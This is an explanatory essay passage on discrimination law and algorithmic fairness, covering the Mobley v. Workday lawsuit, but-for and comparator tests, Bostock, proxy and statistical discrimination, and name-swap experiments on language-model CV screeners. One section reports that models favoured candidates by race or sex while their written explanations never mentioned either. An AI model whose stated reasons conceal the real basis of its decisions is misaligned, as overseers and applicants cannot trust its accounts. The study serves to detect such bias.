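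In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the case's claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). In July she denied Workday's request for an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). In September the plaintiffs asked to represent wider classes of applicants, alleging harm based on race, sex, age and disability. They cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

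Workday responded on 10 November 2026 by opposing those classes and asking Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. If Lin accepts this, there may be no single policy to justify pooling. Workday also says there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it.

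Its filings suggest another comparison. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing these two groups of employers is a sensible way to find out whether the features cause a gap. But it requires knowing how much worse older applicants did than younger ones in each group, which can't be worked out from the accounts of people who failed to get jobs. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

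### The federal retreat

Mobley and the others are pursuing their claims as the federal government withdraws from this area of law. In 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief supporting Mobley, but in April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing disparate impact law a low priority. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the commission's proposal to drop its hiring guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, are further steps in that withdrawal.

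Private plaintiffs can still sue, though. The Justice Department's opinion concerns Title VII, while Mobley's age claim comes under a separate law. Some states are becoming stricter. Mills reports that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

If judges adopted the Justice Department's view that unequal results are only evidence of intent, the comparison group could change as well as the number of lawsuits. Someone looking for a motive has to rule out innocent explanations, most obviously a lack of qualifications. Lin distinguished Mobley's case from an earlier one about intentional age discrimination at Google, in which the applicants did have to be qualified. In the town, a court would then probably compare only certificate holders, among whom the ratio is 1.0, unless the women could show that the employer chose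 the certificate to keep them out.

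## What must stay the same when one person is compared with another?

Selection rates can show that women do worse than men with a hiring tool, but not whether the tool turned down a particular woman because of her sex. That depends on whether it would have made the same decision if she had been a man. American judges call this a "but for" test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about a gay man who lost his job, the US Supreme Court described the test as changing one fact and checking whether the result changes. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) points out that social scientists and computer scientists rely on the same idea.

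It is hard to keep everything except sex the same, because a woman's sex may have affected what she studied, which jobs she has held and how long she spent away from work. Someone who imagines her as a man must decide whether to change these things too.

### Experiments that change only the name

One way to apply the test is to change only the name on an application. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent American employers invented CVs with Black-sounding or white-sounding names. CVs with white-sounding names brought 50 per cent more calls for interviews. Differences in qualifications can't explain this gap, because the economists assigned the names at random. A better CV also helped applicants with white-sounding names more than it helped the others.

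An employer who received the same CV under two names might well notice, so experimenters usually have to compare averages across many employers. With a language model, they can submit the CV under each name separately, without the first submission affecting the second, and see whether a single decision changes with the name.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran this kind of test with 111 real CVs from information technology. They used names to signal whether a candidate was Black or white, and male or female. They told each model to act as a screening agent and answer yes or no. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

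When the prompt contained little other information, the models treated the two sets of names almost identically. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the company was Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The gaps disappeared when these three models had to write out their reasoning first. Gaps returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, though Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

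The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four warnings, but gaps reached 15 points with some individual warnings. Every gap favoured Black over white candidates or women over men, the opposite of what one might expect from the 2004 study. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it.

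An and colleagues (2025) found gaps of only 1 to 2 per cent in a larger study that included job descriptions, which Karvonen and Marks mostly left out. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. But they show a weakness in the method. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, yet the size of the gap depended on the material they shared. A company that tests a model with a bare CV and a short prompt may find no gap, but one may appear when the company adds a paragraph about itself.

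Karvonen and Marks also checked whether the models' written reasoning revealed the influence of the name. They looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. Gardner sees a comparison mainly as a way to discover the decision-maker's reason, and here it was the only way, because the explanations did not reveal it.

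In the open models, whose inner workings anyone can alter, Karvonen and Marks removed most of the gap. These models represent a text as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks found the direction in which these numbers differ, on average, between texts about Black people and texts about white people, and shifted the numbers for every CV to the midpoint along that direction. They did the same for sex. All the gaps fell below 2.5 points. This is close to the comparison that worked for the manager who despises both sexes, where we compared how he treated a woman with how he would have treated her if he had ignored her sex.

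In another test, the researchers left out the names and varied the college affiliation. Some CVs mentioned an alumni network at historically Black Howard or Morehouse, and others mentioned one at mostly white Georgetown or Emory. The models again favoured the candidates who seemed to be Black. A college could also signal prestige or region, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the direction for race, so the models were probably reacting to race.

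This test changes the applicant's college, which an ordinary name-swap holds fixed. If a Black graduate of Morehouse asks how an employer would have treated him if he were white, it isn't obvious whether to imagine a white graduate of Morehouse or of Emory.

### Clara, Mike and Vincent

Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, describe a university that grants tenure, a permanent post, based only on the number of publications. Clara and Mike have each published 12 papers, and the university refuses them both. Vincent has published 18 and gets tenure. If Mike is the comparator, Clara has no grounds for complaint.

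But Clara is a mother. Research on academic careers has found that parenthood reduces women's working time more than men's, because mothers usually do more of the childcare. Suppose Clara has written six fewer papers as a result. Then Vincent, who got tenure, has the record that she would have had as a man.

Álvarez and Ruggieri call Mike a *ceteris paribus* ("with all else equal") comparator, someone whose protected attribute differs from the complainant's but who is otherwise as similar as possible. Vincent is a *mutatis mutandis* ("with the appropriate adjustments being made") comparator, someone who also differs from the complainant in whatever the protected attribute has affected.

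We can write the difference in symbols. Let x be the complainant's record, leaving out the protected attribute, x′ the comparator's record, d a measure of how far apart two records are, and ε the largest distance we accept. An all-else-equal comparator belongs to the other group and satisfies d(x, x′) ≤ ε. For an adjusted comparator, we replace x with x̃, the record the complainant would have had without the effects of the protected attribute, and require d(x̃, x′) ≤ ε. If sex made no difference to how much people publish, x̃ would equal x, and Mike would be the right comparator on either approach.

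Álvarez and Ruggieri suggest that the better comparator may depend on the case. In the 1970s, American orchestras began to audition musicians behind a screen, so the judges could hear but not see them. Sex shouldn't affect how well someone plays, so it seems fair to compare a woman with a man who plays equally well. CVs are different, because an applicant's school and hobbies may reflect race or sex even if the name is missing. Álvarez and Ruggieri think the adjusted comparator might be more suitable for CVs.

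The comparisons with Mike and Vincent also bear on different complaints. The university's refusal of Mike is good evidence that it treats men and women with 12 papers alike, so Clara has little basis for alleging direct discrimination. She can point to Vincent to argue that a neutral rule puts mothers at a disadvantage, which may be indirect discrimination. The university could reply that it needs productive researchers. Much as in the trade certificate dispute, the outcome depends on whether an employer may pass on a disadvantage that arose elsewhere.

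### Calculating what Clara would have published

Vincent was a convenient example, but a court would want to know why Clara should be compared with a man who has 18 papers and not 15 or 25. Álvarez and Ruggieri get the number from a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that describe how some things affect others. A very small one might be:

papers = 15 − 6M + B

Here M is 1 for a mother and 0 for a father. B stands for background factors that being a mother has not affected, such as ability and luck. The calculation has three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his followers call abduction, action and prediction.

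1. Infer the background factors. Clara is a mother with 12 papers, so 12 = 15 − 6 + B, and B is 3.
2. Change the attribute. Set M to 0 and leave B at 3.
3. Recompute the rest. Clara would have published 15 + 3 = 18 papers.

The procedure doesn't support every mother's claim. Suppose tenure requires 16 papers. A mother who published 8 has a B of −1 and would have published 14 as a father, so the university would still have refused her.

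Kusner and colleagues used the same three steps in 2017 to define counterfactual fairness. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if this change to the protected attribute would not have altered it. The university's rule fails that test for Clara, who is refused with 12 papers but would have got tenure with 18. A rule that gave tenure to everyone whose B is at least 1 would pass, since B stays the same when M changes. But the university would then require 16 papers from fathers and only 10 from mothers. A father with 12 papers could complain that a mother with the same record got tenure. The rule therefore treats people alike under adjusted comparators but not under all-else-equal ones.

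The answer also depends on the equation. Suppose being a mother reduces a woman's output by a third, rather than by six papers. Clara would still have published 18 papers if she weren't a mother, so her case gives us no reason to prefer either equation. But a mother with 10 papers would have had 16 under the six-paper equation, which is enough for tenure, and 15 under the one-third equation, which isn't. Álvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that it is difficult to agree on a model or discover one from data. They think a model is still useful because using one forces people to state their assumptions.

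It is also unclear what the number 18 represents. Mossé and colleagues distinguish between asking what would have happened to a person who belonged to a different socially defined category and asking what would have happened if the norms that define the category had been different. For Clara, we can ask how much she would have published as a father in the world as it is, or as a mother in a world where nobody expected mothers to do most of the childcare.

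Álvarez and Ruggieri seem to be asking the second question when they say Vincent represents Clara without the expectation that she be the main caregiver. But if mothers did less childcare, fathers would presumably do more. Suppose Clara and the father had shared the childcare, and each had published three fewer papers because of it, instead of Clara publishing six fewer. She would have published 15 papers and narrowly missed tenure, and a father who now has 18 papers might also have 15. Vincent is therefore a good comparator for the first question but a doubtful one for the second.

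### The law school experiment

To see how much the choice of comparator matters, Álvarez and Ruggieri applied both comparators to data on 21,790 applicants to American law schools, of whom 43.8 per cent were women and 16.1 per cent were not white. They invented an admissions rule that uses only an applicant's undergraduate grade average, weighted at 60 per cent, and law school admissions test score, weighted at 40 per cent. The rule admits applicants whose total is above 20.8.

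Álvarez and Ruggieri then looked for evidence of discrimination with two methods. In situation testing, which uses all-else-equal comparators, a computer finds the women whose grades and test scores are closest to a particular woman's, and the same number of men closest to her. If the rule rejected a larger share of these women than of these men, she has a possible case of discrimination. In counterfactual situation testing, the computer first calculates what grades and score the woman would have had as a man, and then looks for men close to that adjusted record. They also used both methods to compare non-white applicants with white ones.

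The table gives the number of possible cases that each method found.

| People in each comparison set | Race, all else equal | Race, adjusted | Sex, all else equal | Sex, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 296 | 117 | 106 |
| 50 | 61 | 337 | 229 | 253 |
| 100 | 64 | 400 | 258 | 296 |
| 200 | 75 | 476 | 368 | 449 |
| 500 | 108 | 605 | 492 | 605 |

With sets of 50, adjusting the comparator increased possible race cases from 1.7 to 9.6 per cent of non-white applicants. It made little difference to the sex cases, and with sets of 25 it slightly reduced them.

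This is because, in the equations Álvarez and Ruggieri estimated, being non-white lowers an applicant's grade average by 0.22 and test score by 4.64, while being a woman raises the grade average by 0.13 and lowers the test score by 0.61. Under the admissions rule's weights, adjusting for race adds about 2 points to an applicant's total, and adjusting for sex adds less than 0.2. For example, a non-white applicant with a grade average of 3.6 and a test score of 42 has a total of 18.96, well below the cutoff. Adjusting for race raises her grade average to 3.82, her test score to 46.64 and her total to 20.95, which is just enough for admission.

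These estimates come from a simple regression that attributes the whole average gap between white and non-white applicants to race. It doesn't separate out other influences on grades and scores, such as family income. If income explains part of the gap, one has to decide whether that part is a further effect of race or something else, and one can't settle this from the data on grades and scores.

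The rule ignores race and sex, so two applicants with identical grades and scores always get the same decision. All the cases in the all-else-equal columns must therefore come from imperfect matches, in which the men or white applicants had slightly different records from the complainant. The numbers also grow as the sets get larger and the matches get looser, which fits this explanation.

So the adjusted method found people whom the rule might have admitted if race or sex had not affected their records, not unequal treatment that the other method had missed. Álvarez and Ruggieri treat such cases as initial evidence, which a university could answer by showing a good reason to rely on grades and test scores.

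### Can race change on its own?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects the whole approach, arguing in a 2019 article that to equate discrimination with the effect of changing someone's race "misrepresents what race is and how it produces effects in the world". Race affects where people live and study, how others treat them, and how employers interpret the rest of their CV. If race can't be isolated from these effects, a white person who is identical to a Black person "except for race" is not clearly defined.

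*Discrimination Without Traits* (Popescu-Sarry 2023) illustrates this with a case where ear lobes matter more than they seemed to when Xavier refused to hire Zack for having attached ones. In early modern France and Spain, a despised minority called the Cagots were supposedly recognisable by their lack of ear lobes. They had to live in separate settlements, use their own church entrance and stay out of certain trades. If an employer turned away a Cagot, the all-else-equal comparator would be someone with ear lobes who had lived in the same segregated settlement and been shut out of the same trades. It is hard to say in what sense that person wouldn't be a Cagot.

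Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a similar complaint about computer scientists, who have argued at length about what fairness between groups requires but have paid little attention to what a group is. The question matters for causal models, in which one must be able to change each variable separately from the others. Mossé and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing race to colour. Nobody can turn a crimson ball blue and keep it crimson, because being crimson is one way of being red. If having a name like Jamal or a degree from Howard is likewise part of what it is to be Black in America, we can't put race, names and colleges into one model and change race alone.

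Some defenders of the test reply that experimenters only need to change the race an employer perceives, or a signal of race such as a name, rather than race itself. Mossé and colleagues think the same problem arises again, because an employer who believes an applicant is Black may interpret the applicant's college and work history differently.

Their own solution is to describe people at two levels. Suppose someone has trained a bird to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson ball. We can say it pecked because the ball was red, and test this by swapping the ball for a blue one. Any shade of blue will do, because the bird ignores them all. On this approach, race summarizes more detailed facts about a person, such as ancestry, appearance, name and schooling, and changing someone's race means changing some of those facts. Race can then be a cause as long as different ways of changing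 it have roughly the same effect.

This shows that the idea of changing someone's race isn't incoherent, but the condition may not hold. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a CV might affect an employer's decision much more, or much less, than replacing "Harvard" with "Howard". In that case, race has no single effect on the decision.

Even a well-defined comparison can be the wrong one. Suppose experimenters send a man and a woman to the same job interviews, where they give the same answers and, to keep everything else equal, both wear skirts and makeup. An employer who prefers the woman may be objecting to how the man is dressed. The experiment therefore shows more about how employers treat men who defy conventions about dress than about how they treat ordinary male applicants. A similar problem can arise when experimenters send out the same CV under the names Greg and Jamal, because many white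 applicants may have that record while very few Black applicants do.

Mossé and colleagues don't think a comparison has to involve typical people. If someone believes that Black and white pupils from the same mostly white schools deserve the same opportunities, they have a reason to compare those pupils, however few of them are Black. But that reason is a moral one, which facts about race don't determine.

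### Harassment and the circularity objection

Lily Hu's objection, in a 2025 article, would apply even if we could change a person's sex as easily as a name on a CV. Sangiuliano explains it with a case of sexual harassment in which an employer fires a woman for rejecting his advances. To apply the test, we imagine she was a man. If we keep the employer attracted to this employee, he makes the same advances and fires the man for rejecting them, so the woman's sex made no difference. If we instead keep him attracted only to women, he makes no advances and fires nobody, so her sex did make a difference.

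Which of these to keep the same depends on whether a woman who suffers because of a man's attraction to her suffers because of her sex, which is the question we were using the test to answer.

One could try to answer Hu with a causal model. The employer's attraction to this employee depends on her sex, so we should recompute it when her sex changes, just as we recomputed Clara's papers. His attraction to women in general doesn't depend on her sex, so it should stay the same. On this model, he fired her because of her sex, which seems right.

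But the same procedure implies that the university refused Clara because of her sex, since her sex also affected how much she published. Most people would call the harassment direct discrimination, but would hesitate to say the same of a university that counts everyone's papers alike. To separate the cases, we need a rule about which effects of a person's sex matter. For example, we might count only those that depend on the decision-maker seeing her as a woman. This rule is sensible, but it is a definition of direct discrimination, and we would have to accept it before applying the test.

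The test fails in another way when a bisexual employer harasses and fires a woman. If he would have done the same to a man, she would have lost her job whatever her sex. Yet he may still have been attracted to her as a woman. His case resembles that of the manager who despises both sexes, and choosing more carefully what to hold constant doesn't resolve it.

### *Bostock v. Clayton County*

The US Supreme Court faced a choice of this sort when it ruled, by six votes to three, that firing someone for being gay is sex discrimination under Title VII. Justice Neil Gorsuch claimed to rest the decision on the text of the statute and the "simple" test of but-for causation, according to *Not the Standard You're Looking For* (Krishnamurthi, 2022).

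At the hearing, one of the employees' lawyers had described two workers who each tell their employer that they married their partner Bill last weekend. The employer fires the man and gives the woman a couple of days off to celebrate. Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman begin their 2020 article on the case with this example. It makes the comparison as the majority did, changing the worker's sex but still having the worker marry a man. With that change, the worker keeps the job.

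The dissenting justices held sexual orientation fixed instead. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, sets out their comparison. Bostock was a man and a homosexual. If we change only his sex, an employer who objects to all homosexuals would have fired the homosexual woman too. On this comparison, the employer didn't fire Bostock because of his sex.

Three facts are involved: the worker's sex, the partner's sex, and whether the two are the same. Any two determine the third. Both sides thought they were changing one thing, but changing the worker's sex also changes one of the other two facts, and someone has to choose which.

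There are persuasive reasons to side with the majority. An employer who fires a white worker for being married to a Black person can't defend himself by saying that he would also have fired a Black worker for being married to a white person. Mossé and colleagues add that on many theories of gender, expectations about whom men and women should love are part of what gender is. An employer who punishes a man for loving men is then punishing him for not behaving as men are expected to. But these are reasons for a view of what sex discrimination is, and nobody could discover them by applying the but-for test.

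The test still has strong supporters. *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law* defends it as a way to return a confused area of law to a factual question, whether the outcome would have been different but for the person's protected status. That question is factual once people agree on what to change and what to keep the same. They usually agree when the change is to a name on a CV, but the justices in *Bostock* disagreed about what to hold constant.

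### What survives of the test

Álvarez and Ruggieri agree with Kohler-Hausmann that a comparator who shares every detail of the complainant's record can hide the effect of race or sex on that record. But they don't accept that causal models are therefore useless for detecting discrimination, and they object that Kohler-Hausmann offers no alternative. Their adjusted comparator is meant to keep the counterfactual question while accounting for the wider influence of race. They concede that any measure of similarity faces the circularity objection, so they warn against presenting such a method as unbiased.

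This answers the complaint that the usual test ignores the effects of race, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint that race can't be separated from the rest of a person. As an adjustment accounts for more effects, the comparator has less in common with the complainant. In the calculation for Clara, B was supposed to contain everything about her that being a mother had not affected. If being a woman also influenced her ambitions, her choice of field and the help she got from senior colleagues, B may contain very little.

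That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know exactly what Clara would have achieved as a man. It matters less for a name-swap, which doesn't require a theory of what a Black applicant's life would have been like if he were white. If a model approves a CV under one name and consistently rejects it under another, the name must have made the difference. We then need to know only what the name conveyed, which might be class as well as race. To find out, experimenters can try several names or, as Karvonen and Marks did, neutralise the model's representation of race. Gardner's account requires only this kind of evidence from a comparator in a case of direct discrimination.

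Finding no gap in a name-swap experiment is much weaker evidence than finding one. The experiment may be too small to detect a slight bias that adds up over thousands of decisions. An employer may also call back Black and white applicants equally often and then discriminate at the interview. And because the two CVs are identical except for the name, the experiment can't reveal how the employer responds to features that are more common in one group. A model that marks down every long career break, whatever the name on the CV, would treat Clara and a man with the same break alike, so it would pass the test while rejecting many mothers.

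## Can an algorithm discriminate without any beliefs about groups?

Swapping the name on a record can show that a model treats a man and a woman with the same record differently. That doesn't settle whether anyone has discriminated, because philosophers wrote most definitions of discrimination for people, who have beliefs and reasons. A model may have neither, and its developers may never have given it data on anyone's sex.

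### One refusal, three models

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a bank for loans. A model trained on earlier customers predicts each applicant's risk of default, and the bank lends to anyone whose risk is below 10 per cent. Ana's other details give her a risk of 8 per cent, but the model adds 3 percentage points, so the bank refuses her. The 3 points could come from any of the following rules:

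- **Sex:** the model has a column for sex and adds 3 points for every woman.
- **Part-time work:** the model has no such column but adds 3 points for everyone who works part time. That is 500 of the women, including Ana, and 150 of the men.
- **Shopping:** the model adds 3 points for a combination of purchases that all 1,000 women have made and none of the men.

On the motivational reading of "because of", someone must represent Ana as a woman and treat this as a reason to disadvantage her. The model is unlikely to meet this condition. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, notes that predictive algorithms hold no positive or negative attitudes towards the people they assess. Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, an essay on software that predicts reoffending, sometimes call a tool discriminatory, but mean only that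 using it would be discriminatory, because of how it works.

That leaves the developer and the bank. A developer who includes the sex column because she expects women to default more often has treated sex as a reason, even if she bears women no ill will. But she may have loaded 400 columns without thinking about women and let the training process set the weights. The loan officer who sends Ana the refusal sees only a risk of 11 per cent. If the developer works for a software company, she may know about the 3 points but have no say over Ana's loan, which the bank decides without knowing about them.

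The reasons that count should be those of whoever decides to apply the rule to Ana. Once the bank's managers learn that the model adds 3 points for women and keep using it, they have accepted her sex as a reason. Until they learn this, it is hard to find discrimination on the motivational reading. That reading therefore has the awkward result that managers can avoid discriminating by not checking how the model scores women.

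The explanatory reading does not require us to identify anyone's reasons. If the entry in the sex column were "male", Ana's risk would be 8 per cent and she would get the loan, so her sex explains the refusal. Because that explanation involves a representation of her as a woman, the refusal is direct discrimination on this reading. Some philosophers would object that the representation has to be in somebody's mind, and an entry in a database is not.

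| What the model uses | Motivational reading | Explanatory reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Discrimination if whoever adopted or kept the rule took sex as a reason | Direct discrimination |
| Part-time work | None, unless someone chose the rule to exclude women | Indirect discrimination, if the bank can't justify the rule |
| Purchases made by all women and no men | None, unless someone chose or knowingly kept the rule for that effect | Discrimination, but of a disputed kind |

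Part-time work is a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) gives the similar example of a lending algorithm that ignores race but refuses people who attended a particular high school. Companies can choose proxies deliberately to hide discrimination, which lawyers call masking. But according to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), proxy discrimination is probably more often accidental. In its example, an electricity company has written off an average of €1,000 for 5 per cent of the customers in a group, and now demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in it. If most of the group share one ethnicity, people of that ethnicity bear most of the burden, even though 95 per cent of the group caused no such loss.

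The verdict on the part-time rule is about women as a group, and how it applies to individuals is less clear. The rule affects a man who works part time, although nobody would say his sex explains it, and doesn't affect a woman who works full time. Sangiuliano discusses the same problem with a height rule, and considers it unclear whether the tall woman who keeps her job and the short man who loses his are victims of indirect discrimination. Ana's own case depends on whether she would have worked full time if she had been a man.

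### The perfect proxy

The shopping rule is a perfect proxy, meaning that it picks out everyone with the trait and nobody without it, so it has the same effect as the sex rule. It doesn't look like direct discrimination, because it contains no representation of women. It doesn't look like indirect discrimination either, because an indirectly discriminatory rule usually falls more heavily on one group but spares some of its members.

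In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (2025), Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen propose a third category, "non-direct" discrimination. They think it best describes important types of algorithmic discrimination, which hardly existed when people first distinguished direct from indirect discrimination. They also use it to make sense of some cases of implicit bias.

Their proposal avoids widening either of the older categories, but it needs a cutoff for which proxies count. If one man buys the same things, the rule picks out 1,000 women and one man and is no longer a perfect proxy. It would be odd if his shopping changed the kind of discrimination Ana suffered. If nearly perfect proxies also count as non-direct, someone has to decide how closely a proxy must match the group.

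The third category might also include much human behaviour. Aarhus University describes an experiment by Kruse and colleagues which suggests that much of what people think of as race discrimination is a response to proxies for race rather than to race itself. If so, the category could include cases that people now regard as the clearest examples of direct discrimination.

Davies and Douglas use "perfect proxy" in a weaker sense, to mean a set of features that captures everything about race that helps to predict reoffending, so that adding race to the model would change nobody's classification. Such a set needn't identify anyone's race. In the bank's case, hours, salary and length of career might contain everything about sex that helps to predict repayment, even though the bank couldn't work out from them which applicants were women. Perfect proxies in this sense should be much more common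 than rules that pick out all women and no men.

Whether using such a model is direct discrimination depends, they say, on what "on the basis of race" means. It is not direct discrimination if the *concept* of race has to play a part in causing the treatment, but it is if race itself only has to cause the features the model relies on. On the second reading, though, if being a woman causes many women to work part time, refusing them for working part time also begins to look like direct discrimination, which leaves few cases that would count as indirect.

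Davies and Douglas set this question aside and ask whether using a perfect proxy for race is as wrong as using race openly. They conclude that it could be, depending on the facts, under some accounts of what makes discrimination wrong. In that case, removing race from the model does not reduce the wrong.

The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters in European law because a company can try to justify indirect discrimination but generally cannot justify direct discrimination. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can discriminate directly if it relies on a proxy inextricably linked to a protected attribute. They propose checking both whether the feature can stand in for the attribute and whether the model uses it that way.

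According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), UK law has generally required an "exact correspondence" between the proxy and the attribute, as with pregnancy and the female sex. Pregnancy corresponds to sex in only one direction, since it excludes all men but also many women. A shopping rule that affected only 300 of the women and none of the men might therefore count as an exact correspondence too. Some writers would relax the standard and ask only whether the protected attribute is a "but for" cause of the model's output.

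Perfect proxies also make it hard to compare Ana with a man. An all-else-equal comparator would be a man with her purchases, but there isn't one. Since all the women among the bank's customers make these purchases and none of the men do, no one can tell from the bank's records whether default is associated with the purchases or with being a woman. An investigator could still invent a man with Ana's purchases and run his data through the model, which would add 3 points to his risk too. A bank might present this as proof that it treats men and women alike, although the rule has never affected a real man.

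### Statistical discrimination

A bank has an incentive to use an applicant's sex if it helps predict who will repay. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and Edmund Phelps gave the classic model of it in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). Phelps wrote about employers, but the same reasoning applies to lenders.

The bank wants to know how reliable an applicant is, and has only a score that measures this imperfectly. A very high or very low score is partly luck, so the best estimate lies between the applicant's own score and the average for people like her:

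estimate = r × score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how accurate the score is. If the score is perfect, r is 1 and the group average has no effect. If the score is worthless, r is 0 and the bank judges everyone by their group's average.

Suppose r is 0.6, the average reliability is 60 for men and 50 for women, and the bank lends to anyone with an estimate of at least 55. A man and a woman both score 58. His estimate is 0.6 × 58 + 0.4 × 60 = 58.8, and hers is 0.6 × 58 + 0.4 × 50 = 54.8. He gets the loan and she doesn't.

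Phelps showed that a difference can arise even if the averages are equal. Suppose both averages are 50, but the score is more accurate for men (r = 0.8) than for women (r = 0.4), perhaps because the bank has lent mostly to men. A man who scores 60 has an estimate of 58, and a woman with the same score has an estimate of 54, so the bank again refuses only her. Only women with above-average scores are at a disadvantage, since among people who score 40, women have the higher estimate, 46 against 42.

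Nobody in these examples dislikes women or believes anything false about them. Scherr still counts such cases as discrimination because his definition depends on whether someone uses a category to produce a disadvantage, not on hostility. The bank lowers its estimate of this woman because of other women's records, without investigating her further. This is also discrimination on the motivational reading, since her sex is one of the bank's reasons.

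Statistical discrimination can also create the facts that seem to justify it. Eidelson explains that people who expect others to judge them by a visible trait adapt, often in ways that strengthen the original correlation. If women expect banks to refuse them, they have less reason to build a credit history, and women will look like worse risks in the next set of data.

The bank's sex rule automates this kind of reasoning. But a model with more information about each applicant can give less weight to group averages. If r rises from 0.6 to 0.9 in the first example, the woman's estimate becomes 57.2 and she gets the loan. Better data about individuals can reduce statistical discrimination by sex, as long as the extra data isn't just more proxies for sex.

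### Whether a model ascribes an identity

Scherr's account of discrimination begins with people who attribute a collective identity to everyone in a category, which is a belief about what "they" are like and how they differ from "us". The sex rule slightly resembles this, because the model adds the same 3 points for every woman regardless of anything else about her. But the extra points are not a belief about anybody's character, and the shopping rule doesn't contain the category "women".

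Bjerring and Busch (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and identity*, argue that machine-learning algorithms represent people as "statistical individuals". An algorithm describes each person with a long list of numbers, one for each property that might help with a prediction, such as how often they shop online or whether they like science fiction. It then predicts that the person will behave like others with similar lists.

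People ordinarily understand who someone is through that person's body, memories and life story. Bjerring and Busch imagine that a camera has recorded Peter pocketing an apple. Whether we call this theft or an attempt to save his starving children depends on what else has happened to him. If a butterfly appeared in the background of every picture, nobody would think it was relevant to who Peter is. Algorithms give life stories no special importance, and can rely on properties that people would find as irrelevant to who they are as the butterfly is to who Peter is.

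This seems a better description of the shopping rule than Scherr's. It may also make the model sound fairer than a prejudiced loan officer, since Ana's list of numbers might be unlike anyone else's. Davies and Douglas make a related point about the complaint that discrimination fails to treat people as individuals. In the version they find most plausible, the complaint is that race is too coarse a predictor, which is a weaker objection to a model that uses many finer predictors.

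But a statistical individual is still judged by what other people did. The model refuses Ana because earlier customers with similar numbers failed to repay, and she had no more influence over them than over other women. Unlike women, these customers may have nothing else in common and may not know that they form a set.

A model can therefore produce the unequal treatment in Scherr's definition without ascribing a collective identity. People may ascribe that identity afterwards, for example if the bank's managers read in a report that women are worse risks and start to think of women as unreliable.

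### Heinrichs on whether algorithms make things worse

The philosopher Bert Heinrichs defends a more cautious view in *Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He defines discrimination in the moralised sense, so unequal treatment counts only if it conflicts with a shared understanding of which differences between people may be held against them. A society reaches that understanding through moral deliberation. He therefore finds the general claim that algorithms aggravate discrimination unwarranted, but concludes that their opacity threatens the deliberation by which people work out what counts as discrimination.

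The claim about aggravation requires comparing the model with the people it replaces, which critics of algorithms often fail to do. Showing that a bank's model refuses more women than men isn't enough, since the bank's loan officers may have refused even more women. Eidelson cites evidence that algorithms are better than judges at predicting which defendants will fail to appear in court, partly because judges give too much weight to the current charge. In Karvonen and Marks's name-swap tests, the gaps favoured Black and female candidates, so a model doesn't always reproduce the bias one would expect from human employers.

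Eidelson also reports a large body of evidence that algorithms predict bad outcomes far more often for members of disadvantaged groups. He thinks some of this comes from biased data, but much of it can't. In an unjust society, disadvantaged people are more likely to fall behind on a loan, and an algorithm that found no difference would be either distorted or evidence that they weren't disadvantaged after all. These predictions show that injustice exists. Heinrichs can accept this without agreeing that algorithms have increased it.

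Scale is a better argument against Heinrichs. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman argues that data-driven decisions differ from older ones in degree, because organisations that base more kinds of decision on more data may compound more injustice than was possible before. A prejudiced loan officer can refuse only the people who apply to her, and Ana can try another bank. But if both banks use the same model, she gets the same answer. Heinrichs is probably right that no general claim holds for every algorithm, but a model no more biased than the average loan officer can still do more damage once many lenders use it.

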